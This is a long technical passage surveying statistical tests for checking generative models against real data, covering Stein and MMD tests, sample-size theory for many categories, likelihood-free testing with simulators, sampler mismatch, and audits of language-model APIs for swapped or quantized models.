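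None of this helps when P is the distribution of real data. The hospital can compute the probability its model gives a record, but not the record's probability in the patient population. Suppose the model gives a million possible records equal probability, and real patients have only half of them, also with equal probability. Each real record is then twice as probable as it is under the model, but the hospital can detect the error only when records repeat more often than they would under the model. Knowing the model's density therefore doesn't remove the dependence on k.

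When two models both reveal their probabilities, a tester can compare those probabilities directly. Customers of a language model service can use this to check whether the provider has quietly changed the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the service the prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, because other customers' requests and the choice of hardware affect the arithmetic, so a single mismatch isn't enough to conclude that the model has changed. They therefore repeat the request ten times for each version, average each token's log probability, and use the mean absolute difference between the versions as the statistic in a shuffling test.

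One study compared a test based on log probabilities with an MMD test on generated text, the model equality test of Gao, Liang and Guestrin. It used 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights or deleting some of them. Each test's score was how often it gave a larger statistic when comparing the original with an altered version than when comparing the original with itself, so chance is 50%. The log-probability test scored 91.5% and the MMD test 67.0%. The log-probability test reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the MMD test needed half of the weights to be deleted. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the log-probability test and $146 with the MMD test.

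The method needs log probabilities, which not every service returns. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. The method also compares probabilities before the service applies temperature, a setting that makes the output more or less random. If a provider changed only its default temperature, the log probabilities would stay the same while the texts changed.

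### Estimating the score from generated samples

When P is real data and the model supplies only samples, the tester can still try to recover some of the missing information by generating more samples. *A Kernelised Stein Statistic for Assessing Implicit Generative Models* (Xu and Reinert, 2022) estimates the model's score from generated samples and uses it to run a Stein test on the real data, called the non-parametric kernel Stein discrepancy (NP-KSD) test.

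The score has one component for each coordinate. Component i is the slope of the log density of xᵢ given the other coordinates, because the density of the others doesn't depend on xᵢ. The tester can therefore estimate a set of one-dimensional slopes instead of a density in many dimensions. For images, each slope still depends on hundreds of other pixels, so Xu and Reinert also offer a version that replaces those pixels with a summary such as their mean. The test has six steps:

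1. Generate n samples from the model.
2. Pick some coordinates at random.
3. For each one, use the generated samples to fit its score given the other coordinates or their summary.
4. Compute the KSD of the m real data points with the fitted scores.
5. Generate several hundred further sets of m points each from the model, and compute the same statistic for every set.
6. Reject the model if the real value exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

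Steps 5 and 6 are a Monte Carlo test, so a poorly fitted score can reduce the power but doesn't raise the false rejection rate. Xu and Reinert give an example where using the wild bootstrap instead would reject a correct model. Every step needs only generated samples, so NP-KSD is a two-sample test by the definition used here, although it derives from KSD.

Summarising the other measurements by their mean can hide a difference between the model and the data. Suppose a model generates four standard normal measurements. Each has a correlation of 0.4 with one of the others, −0.4 with another and zero with the third. The correlations cancel in the mean, so each measurement is independent of the mean of the other three. The fitted score for each measurement is therefore −xᵢ, as if the model had made all four independent. If the real measurements are independent, they match the fitted scores perfectly,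 and the test has no useful power to detect the model's false correlations. Xu and Reinert state that with a summary, the null hypothesis concerns only the distribution given that summary.

They applied the test to models trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For the digits they used 600 generated and 100 real images, and for the photographs they used 800 generated and 200 real. The real images came from the test sets, which were not used to train the models. The table gives the rejection rates at the 5% level.

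| Data and model | NP-KSD, all other pixels | NP-KSD, mean of other pixels | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple adversarial network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, convolutional adversarial network | 92% | 100% | 73% |
| Digits, variational autoencoder | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Digits, score network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs, convolutional adversarial network | 68% | 74% | 48% |
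| Photographs, score network | 73% | 81% | 57% |

With training images in place of generated ones, no test rejected more than 7% of the time. The version with the mean did at least as well as the full version in every row, probably because it has less to estimate.

NP-KSD's lead over MMDAgg may partly reflect how many samples it uses. Xu and Reinert simulated 500 sets in step 5 in their experiments on artificial data. The same number of sets with 100 images each would add 50,000 generated images to the first 600. But more samples would probably not have closed the gap, because MMDAgg's power grew more slowly than NP-KSD's as n increased in one of the artificial examples. In another example, with 100 real points in 40 dimensions, NP-KSD reached a power of 51% in 8.4 seconds, and MMDAgg reached 27% in 5.0 seconds.

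A high rejection rate doesn't mean that the images look unrealistic. Xu and Reinert also tested CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of real photographs meant to resemble CIFAR-10. The three tests rejected these photographs at rates of 92%, 96% and 83%, each higher than the same test's rate for the adversarial network's images.

Like other Stein tests, NP-KSD is barely sensitive to the weights of well-separated modes, so a tester who already has the generated samples should also count how many fall in each mode.

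### When the sampler departs from the density

Like Stein tests, tests that use the model's probabilities can miss errors in the sampler, whose output may not follow the model's density.

Text is often deliberately sampled from a different distribution than the one the language model computes. A temperature setting T divides the log probabilities of the possible next tokens by T, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%. Top-p sampling, also common, keeps only the most probable tokens, enough to reach a total probability of, say, 95%, and never generates the rest.

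Truncation can have a large effect on whole texts. Suppose a model's probabilities match human writing exactly, and truncation removes 2% of the probability at each token. A human text of 100 tokens then has an 87% chance of containing at least one token that truncation rules out. The model would pass a test of its probabilities on human text, although the sampler could not produce most such texts.

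A tester who knows the sampling settings can apply them to the model's probabilities and test the resulting distribution. But the probabilities a system reports aren't always the ones it used. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list top-p sampling among the causes of such a mismatch. They also warn that converting the output to text and tokenizing it again can produce a different token sequence with a different probability.

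Two programs can give different probabilities even with identical weights and no special settings. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. This matters in reinforcement learning, where developers usually generate text with one program and train the model with another. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the open language model Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the generating program gave "that" the highest probability. The training program, with the same weights, gave a colon and a line break a probability of 56%. Most other tokens in the sentence had nearly the same probability in both programs.

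In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted each generated token's log probability under the training program from its log probability under the generating program. The difference averaged 0.0008 when the generating program used standard 16-bit numbers. Over a 100-token reply, this adds up to 0.08, so a typical reply is about 8% more probable under the program that generated it. Over 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a long mathematical solution, it adds up to 8, or a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

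To save memory, many services store a model's numbers in fewer bits. Yu and colleagues generated solutions to mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model that used 8-bit numbers in every layer. The gap was more than 200 times the standard one, and the solutions were rarely correct. Keeping the first and last layers in 16 bits brought accuracy back to the standard program's level. These results come from training runs in which the model also learned from its own solutions, so the 8-bit program may not have caused all the errors. Still, a test of the 16-bit model's probabilities would not show how good the 8-bit output is.

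In diffusion models, the number of denoising steps matters. Suppose the clean data follow a standard normal distribution and the network has learned the score perfectly. At noise level σ, the noisy data have variance 1 + σ² and score −x/(1 + σ²). A simple deterministic sampler starts with noisy points at σ = 10 and lowers σ to zero in equal steps of size h. At each step, it replaces x with

x − hσx/(1 + σ²).

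With infinitely small steps, the final points have a standard deviation of 1, the correct value. With 100 steps it is 0.96, and with ten it is 0.66. A KSD test on real data with this score would pass in all three cases. Practical samplers choose their steps more efficiently, so they need fewer. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that with a learned score, the final error combines the error from the steps with the error in the score.

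The distribution of a diffusion model's samples can also depend on whether the sampler is deterministic after the initial noise or adds fresh noise at every step. With an exact score and infinitely small steps, both kinds of sampler produce the same distribution. *Closing the ODE-SDE gap in score-based diffusion models through the Fokker-Planck equation* (2023) shows that with a learned score they generally don't. It bounds the distance between the two distributions by how badly the learned density violates the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how noise spreads. Exact likelihood formulas for diffusion models describe the deterministic sampler, so a likelihood test may not apply to images from a sampler that adds noise.

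Guidance causes a larger departure. Image generators use it to make images fit the prompt more closely. At every noise level, the sampler combines two scores, one for images that match the prompt c and one for all images:

γ × (score given c) + (1 − γ) × (score for all images),

with γ above 1. For clean images, this is the score of the tilted density, which is proportional to p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ), and people often assume that guided samples follow this density. But adding noise to the tilted density doesn't produce the combined score at higher noise levels.

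A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose all images follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2, those that match the prompt follow one with mean zero and variance 1, and γ = 2. The tilted density then has variance 0.67, but the deterministic sampler, started from very high noise and run with infinitely small steps, produces samples with variance 0.5. Both values are lower than the variance of 1 in the real images for this prompt.

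*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Bradley and Nakkiran that two standard guided samplers, one deterministic and one that adds fresh noise, produce different distributions, neither of which is the tilted density. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) shows that the guided denoiser isn't the correct denoiser for any data distribution, so a tester can't fix the problem by finding the right density for the combined score. In the setting of *What does guidance do?* (2024), stronger guidance pushes samples towards the edge of the range of possible images for the prompt and makes them less diverse. A two-sample test can detect this loss of diversity, which a test of the unguided model's density would miss.

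When samples from an energy-based model underrepresent a mode, the usual cause is a random walk that hasn't run for long enough. In the mixture of two normal distributions centred at −4 and 4, the density halfway between the peaks is less than a thousandth of the density at either peak, so a walk that takes small steps rarely crosses. If every walk starts on the left and stops early, nearly all the samples come from the left-hand mode, even though the model's density is correct.

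Xu and Reinert used NP-KSD with 100 data points to test a sampler that moves points in small random steps along the score. The test rejected the sampler 6% of the time when the target was a single normal distribution and 12% when it was a mixture of two normals. Their plots show less plausible samples for the mixture. The low rejection rate for the mixture is only weak evidence that the sampler gave the two modes the right weights.

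If the model supplies both samples and probabilities, the tester can check the sampler without real data by testing the samples against the model's density. In the example with two tokens at 80% and 20%, with each token drawn independently, the average log probability should be −0.50, but at a temperature of 0.5 the generated tokens average −0.30 under the original probabilities. With 100 tokens, that average is 3.5 standard errors too high. The same density could still pass every test on real data. The fault would then be in the sampling settings, and retraining the model wouldn't fix it.

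## How many real and how many generated samples are needed

Generating more samples usually takes only computing time, while real data are often limited. Testers therefore want to know how far extra generated samples can make up for a shortage of real data.

For many two-sample statistics, the chance variation depends on the two sample sizes only through one number, the effective size

mn/(m + n).

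The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold, 1.358 · √(1/m + 1/n), is 1.358 divided by the square root of the effective size. For MMD, Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, prove that if P = Q and both samples are large, the spread of the estimated MMD² is inversely proportional to it. (They use the harmonic mean of m and n, which is twice the effective size.)

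With 1,000 real data points, the effective size is 500 for 1,000 generated samples, 909 for 10,000 and 990 for 100,000. It stays below 1,000 however many samples are generated. The rule treats real and generated samples the same way, so when generated samples are scarcer, their number sets the limit. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (Gerber and Polyanskiy, 2022) describes simulations as the scarce resource in climate science.

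Suppose a model gets the mean of some variable wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 real data points, a test of the difference between the means at the 5% level detects the error 61% of the time if there are 1,000 generated samples, 85% if there are 10,000 and 89% if there are infinitely many. With 2,000 real data points and 10,000 generated samples, the test detects it 98% of the time.

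The gain can be larger if the extra samples also improve the kernel. Wei and colleagues compared CIFAR-10.1, which has only 2,031 images, with the much larger CIFAR-10. They trained a neural-network kernel on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.1 and up to eight times as many from CIFAR-10, then tested on the remaining images in the same ratio. The test rejected 67% of the time with equal numbers and 99.9% of the time with eight times as many images from CIFAR-10. A version that used the extra images only for training rejected 82% of the time.

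The factor-of-two limit applies when the statistic is fixed. When the data fall into many categories, the tester can also use extra generated samples to choose the statistic, and those samples can then replace far more real data.

### A million categories

A record with 20 yes/no fields has about a million possible values. Computer scientists have worked out how many records a test needs when the data has k possible values, or categories, without assuming anything about how the probabilities are spread over them. The test must accept the model if P = Q and reject it if the L1 distance between P and Q is at least ε, each with probability at least two thirds. The L1 distance is the sum, over all categories, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance.

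Up to constant factors, the best possible tests need the following:

- √k/ε² real data points, if the tester knows all of the model's probabilities.
- The larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² from each distribution, if the tester has equally many real and generated samples.
- The larger of k/(√n ε²) and √k/ε² real data points, if the tester has a larger number n of generated samples.

*Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013) settled the case where both samples are the same size. Bhattacharya and Valiant (2018), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, found the trade-off between the two sizes when they differ, provided that ε is larger than k^(−1/12). Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, removed that condition with a simpler test.

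For k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give these numbers.

| What the tester has from the model | Real data points needed |
|---|---|
| 25,200 samples | 25,200 |
| 100,000 samples | 12,600 |
| 400,000 samples | 6,300 |
| 1,000,000 samples | 4,000 |
| All the probabilities | 4,000 |

Halving the number of real samples requires four times as many generated samples, until the number of generated samples reaches the number of categories. From that point on, a test that has only samples from the model needs no more real samples than one that knows the model's probabilities, up to a constant factor.

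The gap between the two kinds of test exists only when k is larger than 1/ε⁴, so it closes when ε is small. At ε = 0.03, the known-model formula and the formula for equal samples both give about 1.1 million data points, which is more than the number of categories.

The constants omitted from these formulas matter in practice. Suppose the model makes all million values equally likely, but half of them are really three times as common as the other half, so the L1 distance is 0.5. A 5% test that knows the model and counts repeated records needs about 15,000 real records for 80% power, while the formula without its constant gives 4,000. The formulas show how the requirements grow, but simulation is a better way to choose an actual sample size.

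The calculated sample size also depends on how a paper measures ε. Bhattacharya and Valiant, and Diakonikolas and Kane, state their theorems for the L1 distance, although both papers also use the name total variation. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. For an L1 distance of 0.5, √k/ε² gives 4,000 if ε is the L1 distance and 16,000 if ε is the total variation distance. Both numbers are correct up to a constant, but they can't be compared directly.

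Diakonikolas and colleagues also work out how many more samples are needed to lower the chance of error. If a test is repeated on fresh data and decided by majority vote, the data needed grow with the logarithm of one over the error probability, so going from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the data. With the best test for equal numbers of real and generated samples, the term k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) grows only with the cube root of that logarithm, so the same change adds about a quarter when that term dominates.

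All these tests distinguish exact equality from a distance of at least ε. Measuring the distance is much harder. Bhattacharya and Valiant cite a proof that, with k categories, just telling an L1 distance below 0.1 from one above 0.9 takes on the order of k/log k data points, even if the model is known to be uniform. For a million categories, that is about 72,000 data points.

### Common categories hide differences in rare ones

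If a model makes k categories equally likely and k is very large, the evidence against it comes from repeated records, called collisions. A sample of m real records contains about m²/2 pairs, and under the model each pair matches with probability 1/k. The number of matching pairs therefore has a mean of about m²/(2k) and a standard deviation of about m/√(2k). If the real distribution is at L1 distance ε from the model, the mean is higher by a fraction of at least ε². This increase exceeds the standard deviation once m is larger than about √(2k)/ε², which is the known-model rate.

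When only samples are available, common categories can obscure this signal, as *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes. In the hospital example, with its million possible records, suppose the model spreads half of its records evenly over 10,000 common values and the other half evenly over the remaining 990,000 rare ones. The real patients match the model on the common values. But half of the rare values never occur in real patients and the other half occur twice as often as the model predicts, so the L1 distance is 0.5.

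In 10,000 real records, the rare values would produce about 13 matching pairs if the model were right, but they produce about 25. A hospital that knows the model's probabilities can leave out the common values and count only these pairs, which makes the difference about 3.5 standard deviations.

Without the probabilities, the hospital doesn't know which values are common. The common values add about 1,250 matching pairs, and that number varies by about 40 from sample to sample. If the hospital compares its total with that of 10,000 generated records, the difference of 13 pairs is too small to distinguish from this variation. Matches between a real and a generated record don't help either, because the model spreads its probability evenly over the rare values.

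With 100,000 generated records, the hospital can find the common values, because each appears about five times while most of the rare ones don't appear at all. If the hospital leaves out every value that appears among the generated records, only about eight pairs from common values remain, and the excess of about 12 pairs from rare values is visible again.

A harder example for a tester with 100,000 generated records would have about 100,000 common values, each just rare enough that the sample doesn't reliably reveal it. In general, the hardest case has about n common values with a probability of about 1/n each. Leaving out constants, they produce m²/n matching pairs with random variation of m/√n, while the difference in the rare values adds ε²m²/k pairs. The difference exceeds the variation when

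m > k/(√n ε²).

This rate for unequal samples becomes the equal-sample rate, k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), when m = n, and the known-model rate, √k/ε², when n = k. At n = k, the "common" values are no more common than the others, so they no longer hide differences between the distributions.

### Tests that reach these rates

Bhattacharya and Valiant build their test around the statistic

Z = Σ [(nXᵢ − mYᵢ)² − n²Xᵢ − m²Yᵢ] / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ),

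where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the numbers of real and generated records in category i, and the sum leaves out categories with no records. With m = n, a category with a single record contributes nothing. Two records from the same sample contribute n², and one from each sample contributes −n². If P = Q, the two kinds of match are equally likely, so Z averages zero. Dividing by Xᵢ + Yᵢ stops the common categories from dominating the sum.

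When n is close to k, the test adds a second statistic, which counts the categories with exactly two real records and weights each by 1/(Yᵢ + 1). A repeat in the real data therefore counts for less if the category is also common among the generated records.

They tested Z by comparing the words that follow one word in Google's collection of books with those that follow another. They used 1,000 occurrences of the first word and between 50 and 1,000 of the second. Z clearly separated pairs of different words from two samples of the same word. The total variation distance between the observed frequencies did much worse, because with so few records most of the apparent distance between two samples is noise. In one example, two samples for "wolf" looked as far apart as a sample for "wolf" and one for "fox" restricted to its 100 most common continuations, over much of the range of sample sizes.

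Diakonikolas and Kane handle common categories by splitting them. A tester that knows the model divides each category with probability qᵢ into about 1 + kqᵢ smaller ones and assigns each record in it to one of these at random. There are then at most 2k categories, each with a model probability of at most 1/k, and the L1 distance between P and Q is unchanged. A simple test that counts matches then reaches the known-model rate.

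A tester that has only samples sets some generated records aside and splits each category that appears m times among them into m + 1 pieces. Common categories get many pieces, but the exact number depends on chance. Setting aside more records makes the split more accurate, but only up to about k records.

These rates describe the worst case, and many models are easier to test. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the model is roughly uniform, testing with samples from it works almost as well as testing with its probabilities, even with m = n. If the model's probabilities are known and concentrated on a few categories, their bound replaces √k with (Σ qᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors. For a million categories with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, this factor is about 360, while √k is 1,000.

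### Smooth densities

With continuous data, the tester can divide the space into cells and count how many points fall in each. The theory then needs an assumption about how quickly the densities can change, since otherwise a difference could hide inside the cells. Gerber and Polyanskiy list the known results for densities on a d-dimensional cube that have β bounded derivatives and stay below a fixed height. For a total variation distance of ε, a test needs on the order of

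ε^(−(2 + d/(2β)))

data points. The rate is the same whether the tester knows the model's density or has only samples from it. With samples, m and n must both be at least this large.

The formula follows from the one for categories. A smooth difference of size ε can't be confined to cells much narrower than ε^(1/β), so cells of that width are fine enough to detect it. The cube contains about ε^(−d/β) such cells, and substituting this number for k in √k/ε² gives the formula above. The two kinds of test have the same rate because a bounded density can't make any cell much more probable than the average one, so no cell is common enough to hide differences in the others. Knowing the density improves only the constant. By the effective-size rule, a test that uses the density needs about half as much real data as a two-sample test with equal numbers of real and generated samples.

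Dimension matters much more. With two bounded derivatives, detecting a difference half as large takes 4.8 times as much data in one dimension, 23 times as much in ten dimensions and 134 million times as much in a hundred. These figures follow from the rate that English and colleagues give for two-sample tests, solved for the sample size.

Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, derive the rate for the L2 distance, which is based on the squared difference between the densities, and prove that a chi-squared test on binned data attains it. They also adapt the test to data that lie on a surface of lower dimension, so that the amount of data needed depends on the dimension of the surface. If images with thousands of pixels lay on a ten-dimensional surface, halving the smallest detectable difference would take 23 times as much data. A multiscale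 version of the test adjusts to an unknown dimension or smoothness with little loss of power.

### Choosing between two simulators

Physicists looking for the Higgs boson could simulate collisions with and without the particle, but they had no formula for either density. They wanted to know which simulation matched the collider data. Gerber and Polyanskiy call this problem likelihood-free hypothesis testing. The tester has m real data points and n samples from each of two simulators. One of the simulators is right, and the two differ by a total variation distance of at least ε.

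Let N be the number of real data points that a goodness-of-fit test needs when it knows the model. For k categories of similar probability, N is √k/ε². Up to constants, the tester can reliably pick the right simulator if and only if

m ≥ 1/ε², n ≥ N and mn ≥ N².

With 10,000 categories of similar probability and ε = 0.1, N is 10,000. The tester could use 10,000 real data points and 10,000 samples from each simulator, or 1,000 and 100,000, or 100 and 1,000,000. A test of whether P equals a single model Q would need about 10,000 real data points, however many samples the model generated.

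Even a tester who knows both distributions exactly needs at least 100 real data points. A million samples per simulator are about enough to estimate each distribution to within 0.1. With 1,000 real data points, however, the tester needs only 100,000 samples per simulator, which is too few to estimate either distribution that well.

Choosing between two simulators is easier than testing equality because the tester can use simulations to learn where the two candidates differ. Real data can differ from a single model in many ways, so a tester checking equality has to look for unexpected patterns among the m real data points, which form only about m²/2 pairs. With two simulators, the tester can also pair each real data point with each of the n samples from the first simulator, and a match is evidence for that simulator. About mn/k of these mn pairs match, with a standard deviation of √(mn/k),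 and the right simulator gets an excess of about ε²mn/k matches. The excess is larger than the standard deviation when mn exceeds k/ε⁴, which is N².

The test that Gerber and Polyanskiy study compares two squared distances, one from the real data to each simulator's samples. With few real data points, both distances are too noisy to be useful separately. But most of the noise comes from matches among the real data points, which affect both distances equally and cancel in the difference. The test has an advantage over a test of equality only when simulated samples outnumber real ones. Otherwise, choosing between the simulators is as hard as testing equality, up to constant factors.

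This advantage depends on the assumption that one of the simulators is right. The test tolerates a small error in that simulator, but it picks one even if both are badly wrong. A developer can therefore use it to choose between two versions of a generator, but not to check whether the chosen version matches the data.

The two simulators may also have different numbers of samples, for example if an old one has a large archive and a new one is slow. Kumar, Pote and Scarlett (2026), in *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, allow any probabilities for the k categories, however unequal. For a fixed total variation distance, they show that k samples from one simulator and k^(3/4) from the other reduce the real data needed to about k^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million categories, that means a million samples from one simulator, about 32,000 from the other and about 32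 real data points. If the tester discarded most of the larger archive to make the numbers equal, or ignored the smaller one, the requirement would be √k, or 1,000 real data points. The large archive helps because the tester can use it to find the categories that are common for both simulators, and a category that is common for only one of them is evidence of a difference.

### The trade-off in experiments

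These theorems concern the hardest possible distributions, so Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, checked whether the trade-off also appears in practice. In their first, artificial example with 100 categories, one simulator gave odd-numbered categories a probability of 1.3% each and even-numbered ones 0.7%, and the other did the reverse. Over 10,000 runs, combinations of m and n with the same error rate had roughly the same product mn.

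The same paper reports two larger experiments using MMD with neural-network kernels. In one, the task was to decide whether a set of images came from CIFAR-10 alone or from a mixture in which a diffusion model had generated a third of the images. The other used simulated Higgs data. In both, more simulated samples could make up for fewer test data points. The curves were not symmetric in m and n, whereas they would have been if each sample size only had to exceed the same threshold, as in the theory for two-sample tests on smooth densities.

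These two experiments support the theory less strongly than the artificial example does. Their simulated samples included those used to train the kernel, so part of the benefit of a larger n came from a better kernel, whereas the theorem applies to a fixed kernel.

In the Higgs problem, only a small share of real collisions would contain the particle. Gerber and colleagues therefore also study data in which a share δ comes from the signal and the rest from the background, and test whether δ is zero. With 2.6 million simulated collisions, their best tests reached an expected significance of five sigma (a p-value of about one in 3.5 million), the physicists' standard for a discovery, on 1,100 collisions of which 100 contained a Higgs boson.

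A simple classifier test did about as well. It counted the collisions that a trained network scored above a threshold, as physicists did when they tested for the Higgs boson in 2012. Gerber and Polyanskiy report later work showing that such a test can be close to optimal if the classifier is trained suitably, although they had suspected that reducing every collision to a yes or no would waste information.

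The number of real data points must grow at least as fast as 1/δ², so detecting a signal half as common takes at least four times as much data. For Gaussian kernels and smooth densities, Gerber and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows no faster than 1/δ² as the signal becomes rarer, but may grow exponentially with the dimension as the signal and background become more alike. In high dimensions, a rare signal that differs greatly from the background can therefore be much easier to detect than a common one that closely resembles it.

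## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of test

A tester who can both sample a model and compute its probabilities is never worse off than one who can only sample it, because the first can ignore the probabilities. In *Two Generator Game* (2019), Ding, Yu and colleagues went further, writing that knowing the model "brings higher power" to goodness-of-fit statistics than two-sample statistics have. They therefore trained an image generator to minimise a variant of the FSSD, a fast Stein statistic, instead of the MMD.

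But a particular test may make poor use of the model's probabilities or score. As described earlier, the KSD test has no useful power when a model has two equal, distant modes and the real data come from only one of them. Almost any two-sample test would reject this model with just 20 generated samples, because about ten of them would lie where there are no real points.

### Stein tests against MMD

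Liu, Lee and Jordan compared the two kinds of test in 2016, in the paper that introduced their version of the KSD. They drew 100 data points from a mixture of five normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means placed at random between 0 and 10. In half of their 1,000 trials the model was this mixture, and in the other half they added noise to its means, variances or weights. The MMD test compared the data with 1,000 exact samples from the model. The KSD test made about as many or fewer errors than the MMD test and the classical tests for one variable. Neighbouring means were only 1.7 apart on average, so the components usually overlapped and the KSD's insensitivity to the weights of separate modes hardly mattered.

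The harder problem was a restricted Boltzmann machine, an energy-based model in which hidden two-state units influence the observed variables. Liu, Lee and Jordan used one with 50 observed variables and ten hidden units. The hidden units had only 1,024 possible settings, so the researchers could go through them all to compute the density and draw exact samples, which is impossible for large machines. They then added noise to the connections between hidden and observed variables and tested 100 data points against the altered model.

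Only a likelihood ratio test that used both distributions made fewer errors than the KSD test. The MMD test was run with two different numbers of exact samples from the model. It did worse than the KSD test with the smaller number and almost as well with the larger. The paper gives both numbers as 1,000, so one must be a misprint. When the samples came instead from Gibbs sampling, which alternately redraws the hidden and the observed variables, the MMD test couldn't distinguish a correct model from a wrong one, even though each chain ran for 1,000 steps before a sample was taken.

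The experiment is good evidence for using the KSD when exact samples are unavailable. It is weaker evidence that the score is more useful than samples, because the gap nearly closed once there were enough exact samples. Liu, Lee and Jordan left the comparison with an unlimited number of exact samples to future work. One of their results suggests that samples can be more useful. They approximated the likelihood ratio with annealed importance sampling, which estimates a normalising constant through a long chain of intermediate distributions. This approximation used both densities but separated correct from wrong models less well than the MMD did with 1,000 exact samples.

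The KSD test also needs less computation. Liu, Lee and Jordan give growth rates rather than measured times. For m real and n generated points, computation grows with m² for the KSD and with mn for the MMD. By these rates, the MMD takes ten times as much computation as the KSD for 100 real and 1,000 generated points. The factor is over 100 if the test also pairs the generated points with each other, as a shuffling test must. Generating the samples takes additional time.

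In *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit*, Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton (2016) used their version of the Stein test to measure how far approximate samplers had converged. The two kinds of test aren't really alternatives there, because an MMD test would need exact samples, which the tester doesn't have.

### Auditing language models with samples alone

More recent comparisons come from audits of language-model services. Many companies sell access to open models such as Meta's Llama, and a company can save money by storing the weights in fewer bits or serving a cheaper model. Customers usually see only the text, but the original weights are public, so an auditor can run the original model, draw as many samples as needed and compute the probability of any text. Here P is the service's distribution and Q, the reference, is the original model's. The auditor has samples from P and probabilities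 from Q, as in a test of a model against real data.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality test uses only samples. It is an MMD test with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The researchers tested whether it could detect models that had watermarks or ran at lower numerical precision, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages and replies of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten replies per prompt in each sample, the median power was 77.4%. Power at the 5% level varied a lot from model to model.

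| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The Hamming kernel isn't characteristic, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the original model answers "yes yes" half of the time and "no no" the other half, while the service gives all four combinations of the two words equally often. Both words are equally common at each position for both the model and the service, so the MMD is zero. A kernel that counts only identical replies is characteristic and would detect this difference. But long replies rarely repeat, and with this kernel the test rejected the altered versions of Llama-3 8B only 4% to 5% of the time.

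The ranking of the tests reverses for the mildest alteration, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. With enough samples, other two-sample tests detect this change with full power, while the Hamming test improves only slowly.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, repeated the Hamming test on models with 8-bit weights. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of a model, but these told the 8-bit version's replies from the original's with only 49% to 52% accuracy.

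### Adding the reference model's probabilities

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues let the auditor use the reference model's probabilities too. For each possible pair z of a prompt and a reply, let X_z be the number of times it occurs among the m replies from the service, and let q_z be its probability under the reference. A goodness-of-fit statistic such as

Σ |X_z − m·q_z|

runs over every possible pair. With 25 prompts, 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 5 × 10²⁵⁶ of them. Gao and colleagues therefore summed only over the pairs that had actually occurred. They did the same for the squared differences, Pearson's chi-squared statistic and the truncated chi-squared statistic. They also tried a likelihood ratio statistic, which needs no such shortcut because replies that never occur contribute nothing to it.

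The comparison used Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. Of the five goodness-of-fit statistics, the truncated chi-squared and squared-difference statistics did best, and the likelihood ratio and the sum of absolute differences did worst. The best two had higher power than the corresponding two-sample tests when the auditor had fewer than about 1,000 replies, but lower power with more replies.

Gao and colleagues call the reversal surprising, since in theory access to probabilities should only help. They suggest that the shortcut biases the statistics and so reduces their power. For example, suppose the reference gives ten possible replies a probability of 10% each, but the service returns only five of them. In a sample of 100, each reply should occur ten times, but five occur 20 times each and the other five never occur. The absolute differences add up to 100 over all ten replies, but only to 50 over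 the observed ones, because that sum leaves out the five missing replies.

The auditor could recover that half without listing the missing replies. Each reply that never occurs adds m·q_z to both the sum of absolute differences and Pearson's statistic. Together, the missing replies add m times their total probability, which the auditor can compute by subtracting the total probability of the observed replies from one. The same method works for the squared differences, up to a constant that doesn't affect the test. Gao and colleagues leave such corrections to future work.

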